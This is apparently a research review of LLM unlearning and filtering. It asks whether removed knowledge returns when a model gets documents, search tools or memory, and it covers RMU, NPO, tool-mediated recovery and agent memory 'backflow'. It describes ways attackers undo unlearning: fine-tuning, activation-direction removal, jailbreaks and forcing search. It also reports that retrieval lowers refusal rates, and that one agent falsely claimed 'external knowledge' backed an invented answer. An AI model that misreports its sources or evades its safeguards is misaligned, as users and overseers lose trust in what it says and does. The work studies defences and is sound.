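The test would be worth running because token filtering might give a different answer. Document filtering leaves some medical words in the training data, in the documents that pass the filter, while token filtering may leave hardly any. Rathi and Radford noticed that their filtered models could repeat medical terms from a question but almost always misused them. One described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Their models could also distinguish medical text from other text nearly as well as an unfiltered model, but those with token filtering were much worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease.

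A model trained with token filtering might still pick the right option when the abstract and the answer use the same wording. It could have more trouble when the abstract uses one term and the question another. If so, token filtering would weaken the model's ability to use supplied documents as well as the knowledge in its weights, at least in small models.

Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, but they warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from a few samples that the filter missed, or from a few examples that a search tool puts in its prompt. They think filtering would still be useful then, because a model without the background would have to reason about the subject at length in writing, which would give monitoring software more text to examine.

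## Do unlearned models answer once the forgotten text is supplied?

Filtered models used a supplied abstract almost as well as an unfiltered model did, but results for unlearned models vary far more. With the answer in its prompt, one small model answered between 0% and 94% of questions correctly, depending on the unlearning method.

The published results seem to conflict for two main reasons. First, some experiments put the answer in the prompt, while others put in a hint or only examples of the same kind of text. Second, some unlearning methods damage the model's processing of the forgotten text wherever it appears, including in a document that a user supplies.

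### The opening lines of Harry Potter

In 2023, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich fine-tuned a chat model, Llama-2-7B, to forget the Harry Potter novels. They replaced details specific to the novels with generic ones and trained the model on the altered text. They used GPT-4 to score how well the model's continuations of Harry Potter passages matched the world of the books. The unlearned model's score, called Familiarity, was 77% lower than the original's.

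Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, added either the first few lines of the first book or a general summary to the prompt and measured Familiarity again. The unlearned model's score rose and moved closer to the original model's. They called this in-context relearning, the return of removed knowledge in a model's answers when its prompt includes related or identical material.

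Lynch and colleagues intended the text as a hint to bring back suppressed knowledge "that was not provided". The book opens with the Dursleys of Privet Drive, so a continuation that mentioned Hogwarts would have to draw on the weights. A summary is a less clean hint, because it presumably names some characters and places, and the Familiarity score goes up when a model uses such names, even if it has just read them. Lynch and colleagues didn't give the same prompts to a model that had never seen the books, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from copying.

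In another of their tests, the unlearned model was given no text and did about as well as the original on trivia questions about the series, and better on the short-answer ones. A linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input, could also pick out the answers to easy questions as accurately from the unlearned model as from the original. The unlearned model had clearly kept much of its knowledge of the novels. The lines in the prompt most likely helped it retrieve that knowledge, so the experiment that supplied them is weak evidence about whether an unlearned model can learn from a document.

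*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) reached a similar conclusion about two other methods, LLMU and RMU. Simple changes to the prompt raised accuracy on the removed material by up to 1,750%. This is a relative increase, so it looks larger when the starting score is very low. Further training on harmless data restored the removed abilities.

### The answer in the prompt

In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026) measured contextual utility, an unlearned model's ability to use forgotten knowledge when the prompt states it. They put the answer itself in the prompt.

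Peng and colleagues tested Gemma-2B-IT and Qwen3-8B, which have about 2 billion and 8 billion parameters. Each model first learned about the 200 invented authors in TOFU and then had to forget ten of them, or 5%. The researchers asked about those ten using direct questions, which came with no supporting text, and contextual questions, which came with the TOFU sentence containing the answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked each answer right or wrong, and agreed with a human marker on 97.5% of a sample of 120.

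All six unlearning methods made the models worse at answering when the forgotten text was supplied. On Gemma, scores fell by 15.5% to 100% of their values before unlearning, and three methods, including RMU, brought them down to nearly zero. On Qwen, five methods lowered scores by 13.4% to 100%, and the sixth, UNDIAL, lowered them only slightly.

Peng and colleagues asked Gemma how Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, one of the fictitious authors to be forgotten, incorporates his native Kuwait into his French-focused writings. They supplied a sentence stating that he recalls his birthplace through elements of Middle Eastern culture and his experiences of growing up in Kuwait City. Before unlearning, the model repeated this in slightly different words. After RMU, it kept repeating the syllable "den". After DPO, a method that trains the model to prefer a refusal to the correct answer, it answered only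 "patrie". After NPO, it began with the right phrase about Middle Eastern culture but continued with an invented "Gulf-Fieber". Of the unlearned models, only the one treated with UNDIAL answered correctly.

The next table gives average scores on Gemma, where 1 means every answer was right. It leaves out plain gradient ascent, which also destroyed nearly all of the model's other abilities. SimNPO is a simplified version of NPO, and PDU treats forgetting as a constrained optimization problem.

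| Method | Direct questions | Contextual questions |
|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| UNDIAL | 0.39 | 0.82 |
| NPO | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| DPO | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| RMU | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| PDU | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The methods that stopped the model from answering any direct questions also stopped it from answering any when the forgotten text was supplied. SimNPO and UNDIAL left the model best able to use the supplied sentence, but it could still answer more than a third of the direct questions without it. Peng and colleagues note that UNDIAL's direct scores stayed above those of a model retrained without the ten authors, so UNDIAL had not removed everything it should have.

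The usual tests don't detect this damage. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) compared twelve methods on WMDP and found that RMU struck the best balance between forgetting and general ability. It measured general ability with tests such as school mathematics and instruction following, none of which put the forgotten text in the prompt. A developer choosing a method by these scores could easily pick one that leaves the model unable to use supplied text about the forgotten subject.

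### How the penalty follows the text into the prompt

The damage to contextual utility comes from how unlearning methods make a model do badly on the forget set.

Gradient ascent is the simplest method. Write p(a | q) for the probability that the model gives answer a to question q. Ordinary training raises this probability for the answers in the training data. Gradient ascent reverses the process and, for each question and answer in the forget set, makes

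log p(a | q)

as small as possible. This number has no lower limit, so the training has no natural end, and Fan and colleagues note that it often pushes the model into collapse. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set to limit the harm.

A contextual question depends on a different probability, p(a | q, d), where d is the supplied document. But the question and answer are the same, and the same weights process them. Gradient ascent never uses examples with d in the prompt, so the training does nothing to preserve the model's ability to answer when the document is there. Peng and colleagues add that the reversed training corrupts the model's internal representation of the forgotten words, which makes those words less useful as evidence when they appear in a document.

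NPO, or negative preference optimization, applies the same pressure but eases off. It compares the current probability of the answer with the original model's:

r = p(a | q) / p_original(a | q)

The standard formula, which Fan and colleagues give, simplifies to a loss of

(2/β) · log(1 + r^β)

averaged over the forget set. Training makes this loss as small as possible, which means making r small. The setting β controls how quickly the pressure fades. At the start r is 1, and NPO pushes log p(a | q) down as hard as gradient ascent does. With β at 0.1, the top of the range that Fan and colleagues tried, the push falls to about 40% of its initial strength once the answer is a million times less likely than before. (For an answer of 30 tokens, that means each token is on average about 63% as likely as it was.) This easing helps to explain why NPO damages the model less. But the loss still penalizes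 the correct answer, and according to Peng and colleagues, the penalty carries over to prompts that state that answer.

RMU, or representation misdirection for unlearning, works on activations instead of answers. Let h be the model's activations at a chosen layer, u a random vector that stays fixed during training, and s a number that sets its size. The loss is

‖h − s·u‖² on forget-set text + α · ‖h − h_original‖² on retain-set text

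where α balances the two parts. The first part pulls the activations for the forgotten text towards a meaningless direction, and the second keeps them unchanged on everything else. The formula doesn't distinguish between a question, an answer and a document. Any text that resembles the forget set produces activations that the later layers can't use, so it makes sense that RMU reduced contextual scores to zero. Circuit breaking, which kept O'Brien and colleagues' models from using abstracts, is a close relative of RMU.

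A survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), describes a similar problem with harmless questions. Unlearning can turn words from the forget set into triggers, so that a model gives worse answers to unrelated questions that contain them.

In the contextual test, Peng and colleagues asked the same questions that the unlearning methods had trained on, so the question itself may have triggered the nonsense, regardless of the document. Their experiments don't show whether it did. A user who pasted in a page about Al-Kuwaiti and asked for a summary, without naming him in the request, might get a different result.

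UNDIAL takes the original model's predictions for the forgotten text, lowers the score of the correct word at each point, and trains the model to match the adjusted predictions. Peng and colleagues think this causes less damage than only pushing the model away from the correct answer, because it gives the model a definite alternative to learn. RMU also has a definite target, but that target is noise, while UNDIAL's is still a plausible prediction of ordinary text. Eldan and Russinovich had also trained their model on plausible replacements, which may be why a few lines of Harry Potter could still help it.

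Peng and colleagues inferred these explanations mainly from the formulas and did not trace the damage inside the models. Their experiments with changes to the training provide better evidence.

### Teaching the model to use the text again

They added a third term to the loss. For each question in the forget set, they also put the supplied sentence in the prompt and compared the new model's predictions with the original's:

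KL( p(· | q, d) ‖ p_original(· | q, d) )

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they match. The extra term therefore trains the model to respond as the original model did when the document is present, while the rest of the loss still discourages the answer when the document is absent.

Peng and colleagues applied this change to NPO, RMU and UNDIAL. The average contextual score rose from 0.54 to 0.98 on Gemma and from 0.62 to 0.97 on Qwen. RMU improved most, from 0.00 to 0.99 on Gemma, while its direct score rose only to 0.01. PDU's contextual score also rose, from 0.00 to 0.98, and it still answered no direct questions. A model can therefore fail every direct question and still answer from a document. RMU's nonsense output was a side effect of the method that forgetting didn't require.

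The change did make NPO's unlearning slightly less effective. Its direct score rose from 0.19 to 0.25 on Gemma and from 0.14 to 0.20 on Qwen. When choosing the new term's weight, Peng and colleagues had allowed a rise of up to 0.06, and NPO reached that limit on both models. One possible reason is that the original model still contained information about the authors, so training a model to copy its answers may restore a little of that information.

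The tests described so far used a short sentence that stated the answer. Peng and colleagues also tried longer paragraphs, written by GPT-4o-mini, that supported the fact without stating it directly. With these paragraphs, the repaired RMU scored 0.61 on Gemma, compared with 0.01 for the ordinary version. When the prompt contained the correct sentence and five others that contradicted it, the repaired version scored 0.35. The repair restores the model's ability to use a clear document much better than its ability to use a confusing one.

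Whether a developer should want this repair depends on why they removed the text. Peng and colleagues had protected but harmless material in mind, such as a chapter of a copyrighted book or a person's own records. Someone who asked a company to delete their records may later upload their own file and expect help with it. A model that produces nonsense would be useless to that person, and the repair fixes this while restoring little of the deleted information.

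If the forget set consists of papers on dangerous viruses, the same repair trains the model to answer questions about those papers when they are supplied. This helps anyone who needs help understanding such a paper, whether an attacker or a vaccine researcher. A developer could use the repair for private records and not for virology papers, but has to choose whether to use it for each text.

Unlearning without the repair doesn't reliably stop models from using supplied text either. With ordinary NPO, both models still answered more than 80% of the contextual questions, and with UNDIAL, Qwen answered 97%. RMU blocked nearly all answers, but Peng and colleagues tested it on ten invented authors whose names and biographies were all in the forget set. On a hazardous subject, users could supply papers that weren't in the forget set, and RMU might block fewer answers about those.

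### Five examples that restored nothing

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which supplied text seems to fail completely to restore removed knowledge. The researchers used gradient ascent in 100 successive rounds to remove scientific abstracts and computer code (the forget set) from Yi-6B, a model with about 6 billion parameters. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to zero. It was 0.01% with five examples from the forget set in the prompt, and 78.21% after fine-tuning on the forget set.

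The five examples probably didn't contain the answers. Xu and colleagues describe them as demonstrations from the forget set, placed before the original test inputs, which suggests they were other items of the same kind. An abstract about one experiment does little to help a model reproduce an abstract about another. This experiment was closer to Lynch and colleagues' hints than to Peng and colleagues' open-book test.

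The model also could not have used a document on any subject. In a slightly gentler run, with a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁶ instead of 6×10⁻⁶, its accuracy on the material it was supposed to keep fell from 65.5% to 6.2%. It solved none of a set of school mathematics problems, while the original model had solved 39.6%. Xu and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting. They also measured how far the model's activations had moved from the original's. The examples in the prompt barely reduced this distance, from 31.66 to 30.83, while fine-tuning reduced it to 1.04.

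The failure is therefore good evidence that a few examples can't restore a collapsed model, but it provides little evidence about a working model that lacks one subject and has the relevant document in its prompt.

Xu and colleagues also varied the fine-tuning data. Accuracy returned to 67.28% after fine-tuning on a tenth of the forget set, and to 65.66% after fine-tuning on unrelated text equal in size to the whole forget set. The unrelated text couldn't have taught the model the missing abstracts, so much of what it needed to predict them must have remained in its weights. Some of the recovery may reflect general language ability, though, which the model had also lost.

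### Telling a model what to ignore

In *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2024) left the knowledge in the weights and trained models to ignore any knowledge the prompt named. They had in mind a company assistant that would answer employees fully but withhold confidential information from outside consultants.

In this method, the prompt includes a word between two special markers, followed by a question. The model should reply "forgot" if the question concerns the marked word and answer as usual otherwise. For example, if the question is where to find the Eiffel Tower, the model should reply "forgot" when the marked word is "Paris" and "Paris" when the marked word is "Japan".

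After this training, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 replied "forgot" to 85% of the questions about real authors that it should have refused, and it answered 80% of the others correctly. The training data was also about real authors. On questions about general world facts, the model replied "forgot" to 92.3% of those it should have refused, but it answered only 42.7% of the others correctly. It had learned the rule imperfectly, and outside the subject it was trained on, it lost many of the answers it was allowed to give.

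Takashiro and colleagues then examined the models' layers with the logit lens, which shows what word each layer's activations would produce if that layer were the last. In the Eiffel Tower example, "Paris" appeared in the middle layers, and "forgot" replaced it only in the final one. They conclude that models "pretend to forget". Their summary figures support this phrase less than the example does, because by their formula the correct answer was the top word in an average of at most 0.42 layers per question.

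These prompts included the name of the thing to ignore but no document about it, so the correct answers came from the weights. A developer might use similar training to make a model ignore supplied documents on a marked subject, but Takashiro and colleagues didn't test that. Like a content filter, this approach would work only where a company controls the prompt.

### Suppressed knowledge and absent knowledge

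A model that fails a closed-book test may lack the knowledge, or training may have suppressed knowledge that is still in its weights. Models in these two cases tend to behave differently when given a document or fine-tuned.

A model that lacks the knowledge can usually still use a document that supplies it, but an attacker who fine-tunes the model has to teach it the subject. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use supplied abstracts, but they still didn't match the unfiltered model after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning.

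Suppression can stop a model from using supplied text, as RMU did, but relatively little further training usually weakens it. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned their unlearned models on the forget set for 100 steps of four passages each, or at most 400 passages. This weakened unlearning across the methods, although generally less for those designed to resist such training. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, a model's accuracy on the forget set was 48.9% after a mild form of RMU and 79.8% after retraining on that set. For UNDIAL, the figures were 46.5% and 79.5%.

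An attacker can sometimes recover unlearned knowledge without training the model. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* reports an attack by Łucki and colleagues that removes certain directions from a model's activations as it runs. This raised an unlearned model's score on WMDP-Bio to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. The attack requires access to the model's internals, but its success shows that the knowledge was still there.

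Failing to answer questions when the forgotten text is supplied counts against an unlearning method, because exact unlearning would leave the model able to read that text and answer from it. RMU's score of zero on contextual questions is therefore better evidence of suppression than of especially thorough forgetting.

However, a model's ability to answer from supplied text doesn't show that the knowledge is gone from its weights. UNDIAL left Qwen able to answer 97% of contextual questions, but in Xu and colleagues' experiments, retraining restored what a UNDIAL model had lost. The repair that Peng and colleagues added to RMU probably has the same weakness, since it changes how the model treats supplied text and wasn't designed to erase anything more from the weights. A developer who used either method on a hazardous subject could end up with a model that answers from documents and also relearns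 the subject quickly.

Suppression that survives fine-tuning may be possible. Xu and colleagues combined gradient difference with WAGLE, a technique that changes only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 27.8%, and fine-tuning on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5%. But accuracy on the retain set also fell, from 65.5% to 51.4%. Fine-tuning on unrelated text is also a milder attack than fine-tuning on the forget set. In their main experiments, fine-tuning on as little as a tenth of the forget set restored performance.

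Which weakness matters more depends on who holds the weights. If a company keeps them private and doesn't offer fine-tuning, suppression that stops the model from using supplied documents provides some protection that the mere absence of knowledge can't. Prompts written to defeat the suppression may still work. Fan and colleagues found that RMU and similar methods were generally more vulnerable to jailbreaks than NPO and similar methods. If the weights are open, an attacker can remove the suppression by fine-tuning the model before supplying the document.

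## What happens when the model can search for the missing knowledge itself?

In the experiments described so far, a researcher chose the passage and put it in the prompt. An agent can find the passage itself. It is a language model connected to software that runs tools, such as a web search or a database, when the model requests them. In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave such tools to unlearned models, which then answered many questions whose answers they had appeared to forget. The researchers call this tool-mediated recovery.

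### How the agent finds an answer

At each step, the model writes either a final answer or a request that names a tool and some search terms. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and lets the model continue. Chen and colleagues write a complete run, which they call a trajectory, as

τ = (x, a₁, o₁, …, a_K, o_K, y)

where x is the user's question, each a is something the model did, each o is what the tool returned, and y is the final answer.

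One question asked what Harry Potter put in his mouth before wading into the lake for the second task. Without tools, the model answered "a sugar Quill". With tools, it searched a database of passages from the novels, received one in which Harry takes some gillyweed from the library, and correctly answered "gillyweed".

The agents could search the web and Wikipedia and open the pages they found. They also had two local databases, one with passages from the Harry Potter books in MUSE and one with summaries about the famous people in RWKU. The local databases make the experiment repeatable, but they also make the search easy because somebody has already collected the right documents.

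The team tested three models from the Qwen family, with about 4, 7 and 8 billion parameters. For RWKU, they used 100 famous people as the targets to be forgotten. The RWKU score is the largest percentage of the correct answer's words that can be found in the same order in the model's answer, even if other words come between them, so a score of 60 doesn't mean the model got 60% of the questions right.

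### Unlearned and intact models with the same tools

On RWKU, unlearning with NPO lowered the smallest model's score on the forgotten people from 57.7 to 44.6. With tools, the unlearned model scored 68.6, higher than the original model's score from its weights alone.

On its own, that 24-point rise exaggerates the failure of unlearning, because tools help any model answer questions about famous people. The original model's score also rose, from 57.7 to 74.6. For every model that Chen and colleagues treated with NPO, the table compares the unlearned and original versions when both can search, which shows what unlearning still achieves in a product with a search tool.

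| Test and model | Intact, no tools | Unlearned, no tools | Gap | Intact, with tools | Unlearned, with tools | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWKU, Qwen-3-4B | 57.7 | 44.6 | 13.1 | 74.6 | 68.6 | 6.0 |
| RWKU, Qwen-2.5-7B | 49.3 | 35.1 | 14.2 | 67.6 | 61.7 | 5.9 |
| RWKU, Qwen-3-8B | 58.2 | 28.3 | 29.9 | 86.7 | 86.0 | 0.7 |
| MUSE, Qwen-3-4B | 37.9 | 9.7 | 28.2 | 43.3 | 29.8 | 13.5 |
| MUSE, Qwen-2.5-7B | 17.7 | 10.0 | 7.7 | 34.9 | 32.9 | 2.0 |

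Tools cut the gap by more than half in all five cases. In the third row, they removed it almost completely, although unlearning had lowered that model's score the most. In the fourth row, nearly half of the gap remained.

Some narrowing is what we would expect from any search that works. Suppose the tools supply a usable answer to a share t of the questions, whichever model is asking, and that each model falls back on its weights for the rest. Then

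gap with tools = (1 − t) × gap without tools

For the smallest model on RWKU, the remaining gap of 6.0 is 46% of 13.1, so t would be about 54%. Real searches are more complicated, since the two models may search at different times and use different terms. But the formula shows why unlearning might still protect information that is hard to find. If the tools rarely return the answer, t is close to zero and the gap stays nearly as large as before. Famous people and Harry Potter, by contrast, are among the easiest subjects to look up.

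Tools widened the gap for some unlearning methods. On the smallest model, it grew from 11.9 points to 13.5 after gradient ascent, and from 6.6 to 7.5 after DPO. On plain questions, tools raised the gradient-ascent model's score only from 38.1 to 39.8, while the intact model's rose from 55.2 to 79.8. Peng and colleagues found that gradient ascent damages a model's ability to use a supplied sentence, and the same damage may have stopped this model from using its search results. If so, the effect depended on how the question was worded. On adversarially worded questions, the gradient-ascent model scored 74.2 with tools, level with the intact model's 74.1.

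These scores don't show whether NPO removed the knowledge from the weights, because Chen and colleagues did not give the same tools to a model that had never trained on the forgotten material. They argue that if the developer has promised that the model will not disclose the target information, a correct answer is still a failure, even if the model cites a source for it.

### Searching, reading and remembering

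Agent software changes a model's instructions and the format of the conversation as well as its access to documents, so Chen and colleagues also ran the smallest model in the same software with the tools switched off. The intact model's score rose from 57.7 to 62.2, and the unlearned NPO model's rose from 44.6 to 45.8. The tools therefore accounted for 22.8 points of the NPO model's 24-point gain.

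We can't tell from that test whether the agent read each answer in a search result or remembered it after reading something related. One question was about the birthplace of the person who wrote "King's stories" of horror and suspense. Without tools, the unlearned model replied that Robert Louis Stevenson was born in Edinburgh. With tools, it ran a search, wrote that the search had returned no specific result about the birthplace, and then answered "based on general knowledge" that Stephen King was born in Portland, Maine.

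The answer is correct and, if the model described its search accurately, came from the weights. The search results helped the model recall residual knowledge, much as a few lines of Harry Potter helped the model that Lynch and colleagues tested. A researcher could separate such recall from what the tools supply by deleting the target documents from the database and rerunning the questions, so that the agent receives related results but never the answer.

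Chen and colleagues also found that unlearned agents generally called tools more often than intact ones did when asked about the forgotten people. After NPO, the smallest model used a tool on 76.6% of these questions. The researchers suggest that the agents used tools as another way to recover the answer. One possible reason is that the model was told to use tools when it was unsure, and a model that has lost an answer is likely to be unsure more often.

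Unlearning can therefore lead an agent to look up the information its developer removed. This may explain why the largest model, when given tools, scored 92.9 on plain questions after unlearning, while the intact version scored 67.9. Tools barely helped the intact model, which scored 65.0 without them. Perhaps the intact model answered from its weights, sometimes wrongly, while the unlearned model ran a search. The published tool-use rates don't cover this model, so this is only a guess.

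### Training a model not to look

Chen and colleagues propose a second stage of training that tries to stop the recovery. They call the two stages together agentic tool unlearning. The first stage is an ordinary method such as NPO. In the second, the model answers questions in a simulated environment with working tools, and a separate model, Qwen-2.5-7B, judges each whole trajectory, including the searches and their results. For questions about the forgotten subject, the judge uses this scale:

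| Reward | What happened in the trajectory |
|---|---|
| +1.0 | The model refused or gave an uninformative answer |
| +0.3 | The answer was ambiguous and didn't clearly reveal the target |
| −0.5 | The model searched for the target, but nothing revealed it |
| −1.0 | Information about the target appeared somewhere in the trajectory |
| −2.0 | The final answer revealed the target |

This scale penalizes a search even when the model leaves the result out of its answer. For all other questions, a correct and helpful answer earns +1.0, and a needless refusal or a serious fabrication earns −1.0. The team also included 80 tasks that need tools but are unrelated to the forgotten subject, such as checking a calendar for conflicts. Without such tasks, a model might learn to stop using tools.

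For each question, the model produces four trajectories. If the judge gives trajectory i the reward R_i, its advantage is

A_i = (R_i − mean of the four rewards) / standard deviation of the four rewards

Training makes trajectories with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. When possible, the team made sure that at least two of the four trajectories ended in a safe answer, such as "I do not know", so that the model had better examples to learn from. A further penalty keeps the model close to its state after the first stage, which helps preserve what that stage achieved.

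With tools, the smallest model's RWKU score on the forgotten people fell from 68.6 to 47.5. Tools now raised its score by only 2.4 points compared with the same software without them. The largest model's score fell from 86.0 to 33.8. On MUSE, the scores fell from 29.8 to 15.8 for the smallest model and from 32.9 to 22.4 for Qwen-2.5-7B. Fine-tuning the smallest model to give fixed refusals took about half as long as rewarding whole trajectories, but lowered its RWKU score only to 59.9.

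After the training, the smallest model's score on related people and facts, which it was supposed to keep, fell from 60.6 to 55.8, while the largest model's rose from 80.7 to 85.7. The smallest model still used tools on 63.6% of the forget questions.

The scale for forget questions does not explicitly penalize false answers. After the second stage, one model searched for the author of a collection by H. P. Lovecraft, found nothing useful, and named Ramsey Campbell, adding that "external knowledge" confirmed it. A user would have no reason to suspect that the model's training had discouraged the right answer.

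Chen and colleagues tested how well the new behaviour carried over to other conditions. When they replaced several search tools with similar ones, the smallest model still scored only 46.7. In a small experiment on Stephen King, they trained on 28 questions and tested on 19 others, and the score fell from 52.6 to 36.8.

Direct instructions to search worked better against the second training stage. Anyone who builds an agent from a released model can instruct it to search before every answer. With that instruction, the score rose to 59.6, slightly above the 57.7 the intact model achieved without tools. The model trained only with NPO reached 89.9 under the same instruction, so the second stage still made a large difference. The researchers acknowledge that some recovery remains possible, especially when a tool states the answer plainly or when agents use tools unlike those in training.

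The result also depends heavily on the judge. Two people scored 72 trajectories by hand, and the Qwen-2.5-7B judge's rewards matched theirs as positive, negative or zero in 83.3% of cases. When the team trained the smallest model with a newer, slightly larger judge, agreement was only 61.1% and the final score was 60.0 instead of 47.5.

This second stage suppresses a behaviour rather than removing knowledge by the standard of retraining, since a model retrained without the Harry Potter novels would not be expected to avoid looking them up. Like a content filter, the model has to recognise the forgotten subject to avoid searching for it. The tests covered instructions and tools but not further fine-tuning, which weakened several earlier forms of suppression.

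### When the agent keeps notes

Many agents also have a persistent memory, a store of past conversations, notes and summaries that the software searches in later sessions. *Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes "backflow", in which the memory and the weights can each restore what a developer deleted from the other.

Suppose a literary agency uses such an agent, and Odile Brandt asks the agency to delete everything about her family. The agency uses unlearning to remove her biography from the weights but overlooks a stored note that her mother kept bees. When someone asks about Brandt, the software puts the note in the prompt, the model answers from it, and the software saves the conversation as a new note. If the agency later fine-tunes the model on its stored conversations, it puts the fact back in the weights too.

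Now suppose the agency deletes every note but leaves the weights unchanged. Someone asks why there is so much honey in Brandt's novels. The weights still encode the biography, so the model's answer mentions her mother's bees. The software saves that answer, which puts the deleted fact back in the memory.

To prevent this, Wang and colleagues delete from both places in a fixed order. The software first adds the chosen records to a blocklist so that no search can return them. It then follows links from each record to everything derived from it, such as summaries and reflections. If other records support a derived item, the software keeps it and updates its links; otherwise it deletes the item. It deletes the chosen records last. A summary that covers Brandt and three other novelists would survive, so the software also has to update its text, or it will still mention the bees.

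Only then does training change the weights. Its loss is

L = cross-entropy on the retain set + λ · T² · KL( p ‖ p_random ) on the forget set

Cross-entropy is the ordinary training loss for correct answers. In the second part, p is the model's distribution over possible next words, and p_random is that of an untrained network with random weights. This part pushes the model towards uninformative answers about the forgotten material. λ controls the strength of this push, and T smooths the two distributions before they are compared. Because the memory is already clean, the model can't relearn the deleted facts from it during training.

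The researchers tested the method on an 8-billion-parameter medical model with 2,000 stored memories, aiming to make it forget 100 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The memory system's score on those questions fell from 78% before deletion to 14% afterwards, while its score on the material to be kept rose from 54% to 56%. In a separate test that stored, used and then deleted records, searches no longer found any of the deleted ones.

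The results for the whole agent are harder to interpret. After deletion, its accuracy fell from 89.3% to 73.0% on the forgotten questions and rose from 91.0% to 92.5% on other test questions. Since the agent scored about the same on both sets before deletion, an agent that had never encountered the 100 forgotten questions would probably get about 90% of them right from its general medical knowledge. If so, the training made the model worse at those questions than if it had never seen them, much as RMU did to the models of Peng and colleagues.

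Most of that fall also came from changing the weights. The model scored 74.3% on the forgotten questions when only the weights were changed, and 85.7% when only the memory was cleaned. Doing both lowered the score by little more than a point compared with changing the weights alone. It also made it harder to tell from the model's outputs which questions had been in its training data. On this standard privacy test, where 0.5 means no better than guessing, the result was 0.552 with both changes and 0.583 with the weights alone.

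These measurements support cleaning the memory, since a record that a search can find can also reach the prompt. They give little evidence of how often backflow happens, because they don't count facts that returned to one store from the other over many sessions. Wang and colleagues mention a case study in which deleting facts from only one store could lead to backflow. Backflow is plausible whenever an agent saves its own answers, but nobody has measured how quickly the deleted facts would return.

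### A benchmark where tools lowered the scores

AUBench, a recent benchmark, seems to contradict the finding that tools bring removed knowledge back. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, extending TOFU's questions about invented authors to agents with memory and search. They unlearned ten of the 200 invented authors from two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama-3.1 and Qwen3, using three methods on each. They tested the resulting six models alone, with a memory, with a search tool and with both. The score measures how many words the answer shares with the correct one, with a penalty for extra words.

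The averages for the six models, calculated from the published scores, were:

| Condition | Forgotten authors | Retained authors |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 29.7 | 34.9 |
| With memory | 33.7 | 56.8 |
| With search tool | 12.9 | 17.3 |

With the memory, scores on the forgotten authors rose for five of the six models. Lin and colleagues take this to suggest that memory can restore answers that unlearning had removed. Whether they are right depends on what the memory contained, which they describe inconsistently. In the section on how they built the benchmark, they describe profiles of all 200 authors, including the ten to be forgotten. But in a caption, they write that the memory and the searchable profiles "contain no record of the forget entity".

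The scores fit the caption better. The memory added about 22 points for the retained authors and only 4 for the forgotten ones. If it had held the same kind of notes about both, we would expect more similar gains, unless unlearning had also damaged the models' ability to use notes about the forgotten authors. In one example that also fits the caption, a model with the search tool was asked about the early life of Raven Marais, a forgotten author, and described the childhood of Simon Makoni instead. A missing page on Marais could well explain that mistake, but so could a bad search.

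If the caption is right, the small rise can't be reintroduction, because the memory held none of the removed knowledge. The notes about other authors may instead have shown the models what a typical answer looks like, or helped them retrieve residual knowledge. Some of the rise may be real recovery if the caption is wrong. That remains possible because, in the same example, the model's answer with the memory correctly identified Marais's mother as a zoologist, a detail missing from its answer without the memory.

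With the search tool, the models also became much worse at questions about the authors they were supposed to remember, so the fall in their scores on forgotten authors doesn't show that they were protected. The Qwen models gave empty answers to between 24.5% and 58% of questions about the forgotten authors. The Llama models always wrote something, and two of the three called the tool on 96% of those questions, but their answers were still poor. Lin and colleagues suggest that what remained in the weights conflicted with the search results. They also acknowledge that the low scores on retained authors limit what we can learn from the benchmark about recovery through tools.

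Nobody ran the intact models with the memory or the search tool, so the comparison that was informative for Chen and colleagues' models is missing here. If the intact models had also done badly, the poor results would be due to the search system, not the unlearning. Lin and colleagues describe a reference agent that knows only the retained authors, but their results don't include its scores.

AUBench shows that testing a model alone can rank unlearning methods misleadingly, though it can't settle whether memory or tools reintroduce removed knowledge. On Qwen without memory or tools, a method that keeps the model close to its original predictions on retained material had the lowest score on questions about forgotten authors, 16.8. With both memory and tools, the same model had the highest score, 36.9. It used the search tool on only 0.5% of those questions, so search can't explain the change.

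### A change in willingness

Search can also make a model refuse less often. Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, gave five models access to Wikipedia or the web and measured how often they refused harmful or biased requests. On one set of harmful requests, a small Qwen model refused 96% of the time without tools, 68% with Wikipedia and 55% with one of the web agents. GPT-4o-mini refused 96%, 85% and 89% of the time in the same three setups. Instructions to consider ethical concerns restored some of the refusals but usually not all.

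More information doesn't appear to be the main reason. In tests on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, a single retrieved document was enough to reduce refusals noticeably, and retrieving more made only a small further difference. A better search method found 49.7% of the relevant documents on a separate fact-checking test, compared with 16.8% for the standard method, yet the model with the better search was often slightly safer. If the model had complied because it finally had the necessary facts, a better search should have made matters worse. (The fact-checking test doesn't tell us how well either method finds harmful material, so this evidence is indirect.)

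Yu and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Retrieved text may shift the model from judging a request to summarising sources, or instructions to retrieve and answer may outweigh safety instructions. Both explanations concern what the model treats as its task and could hold even if it learned nothing.

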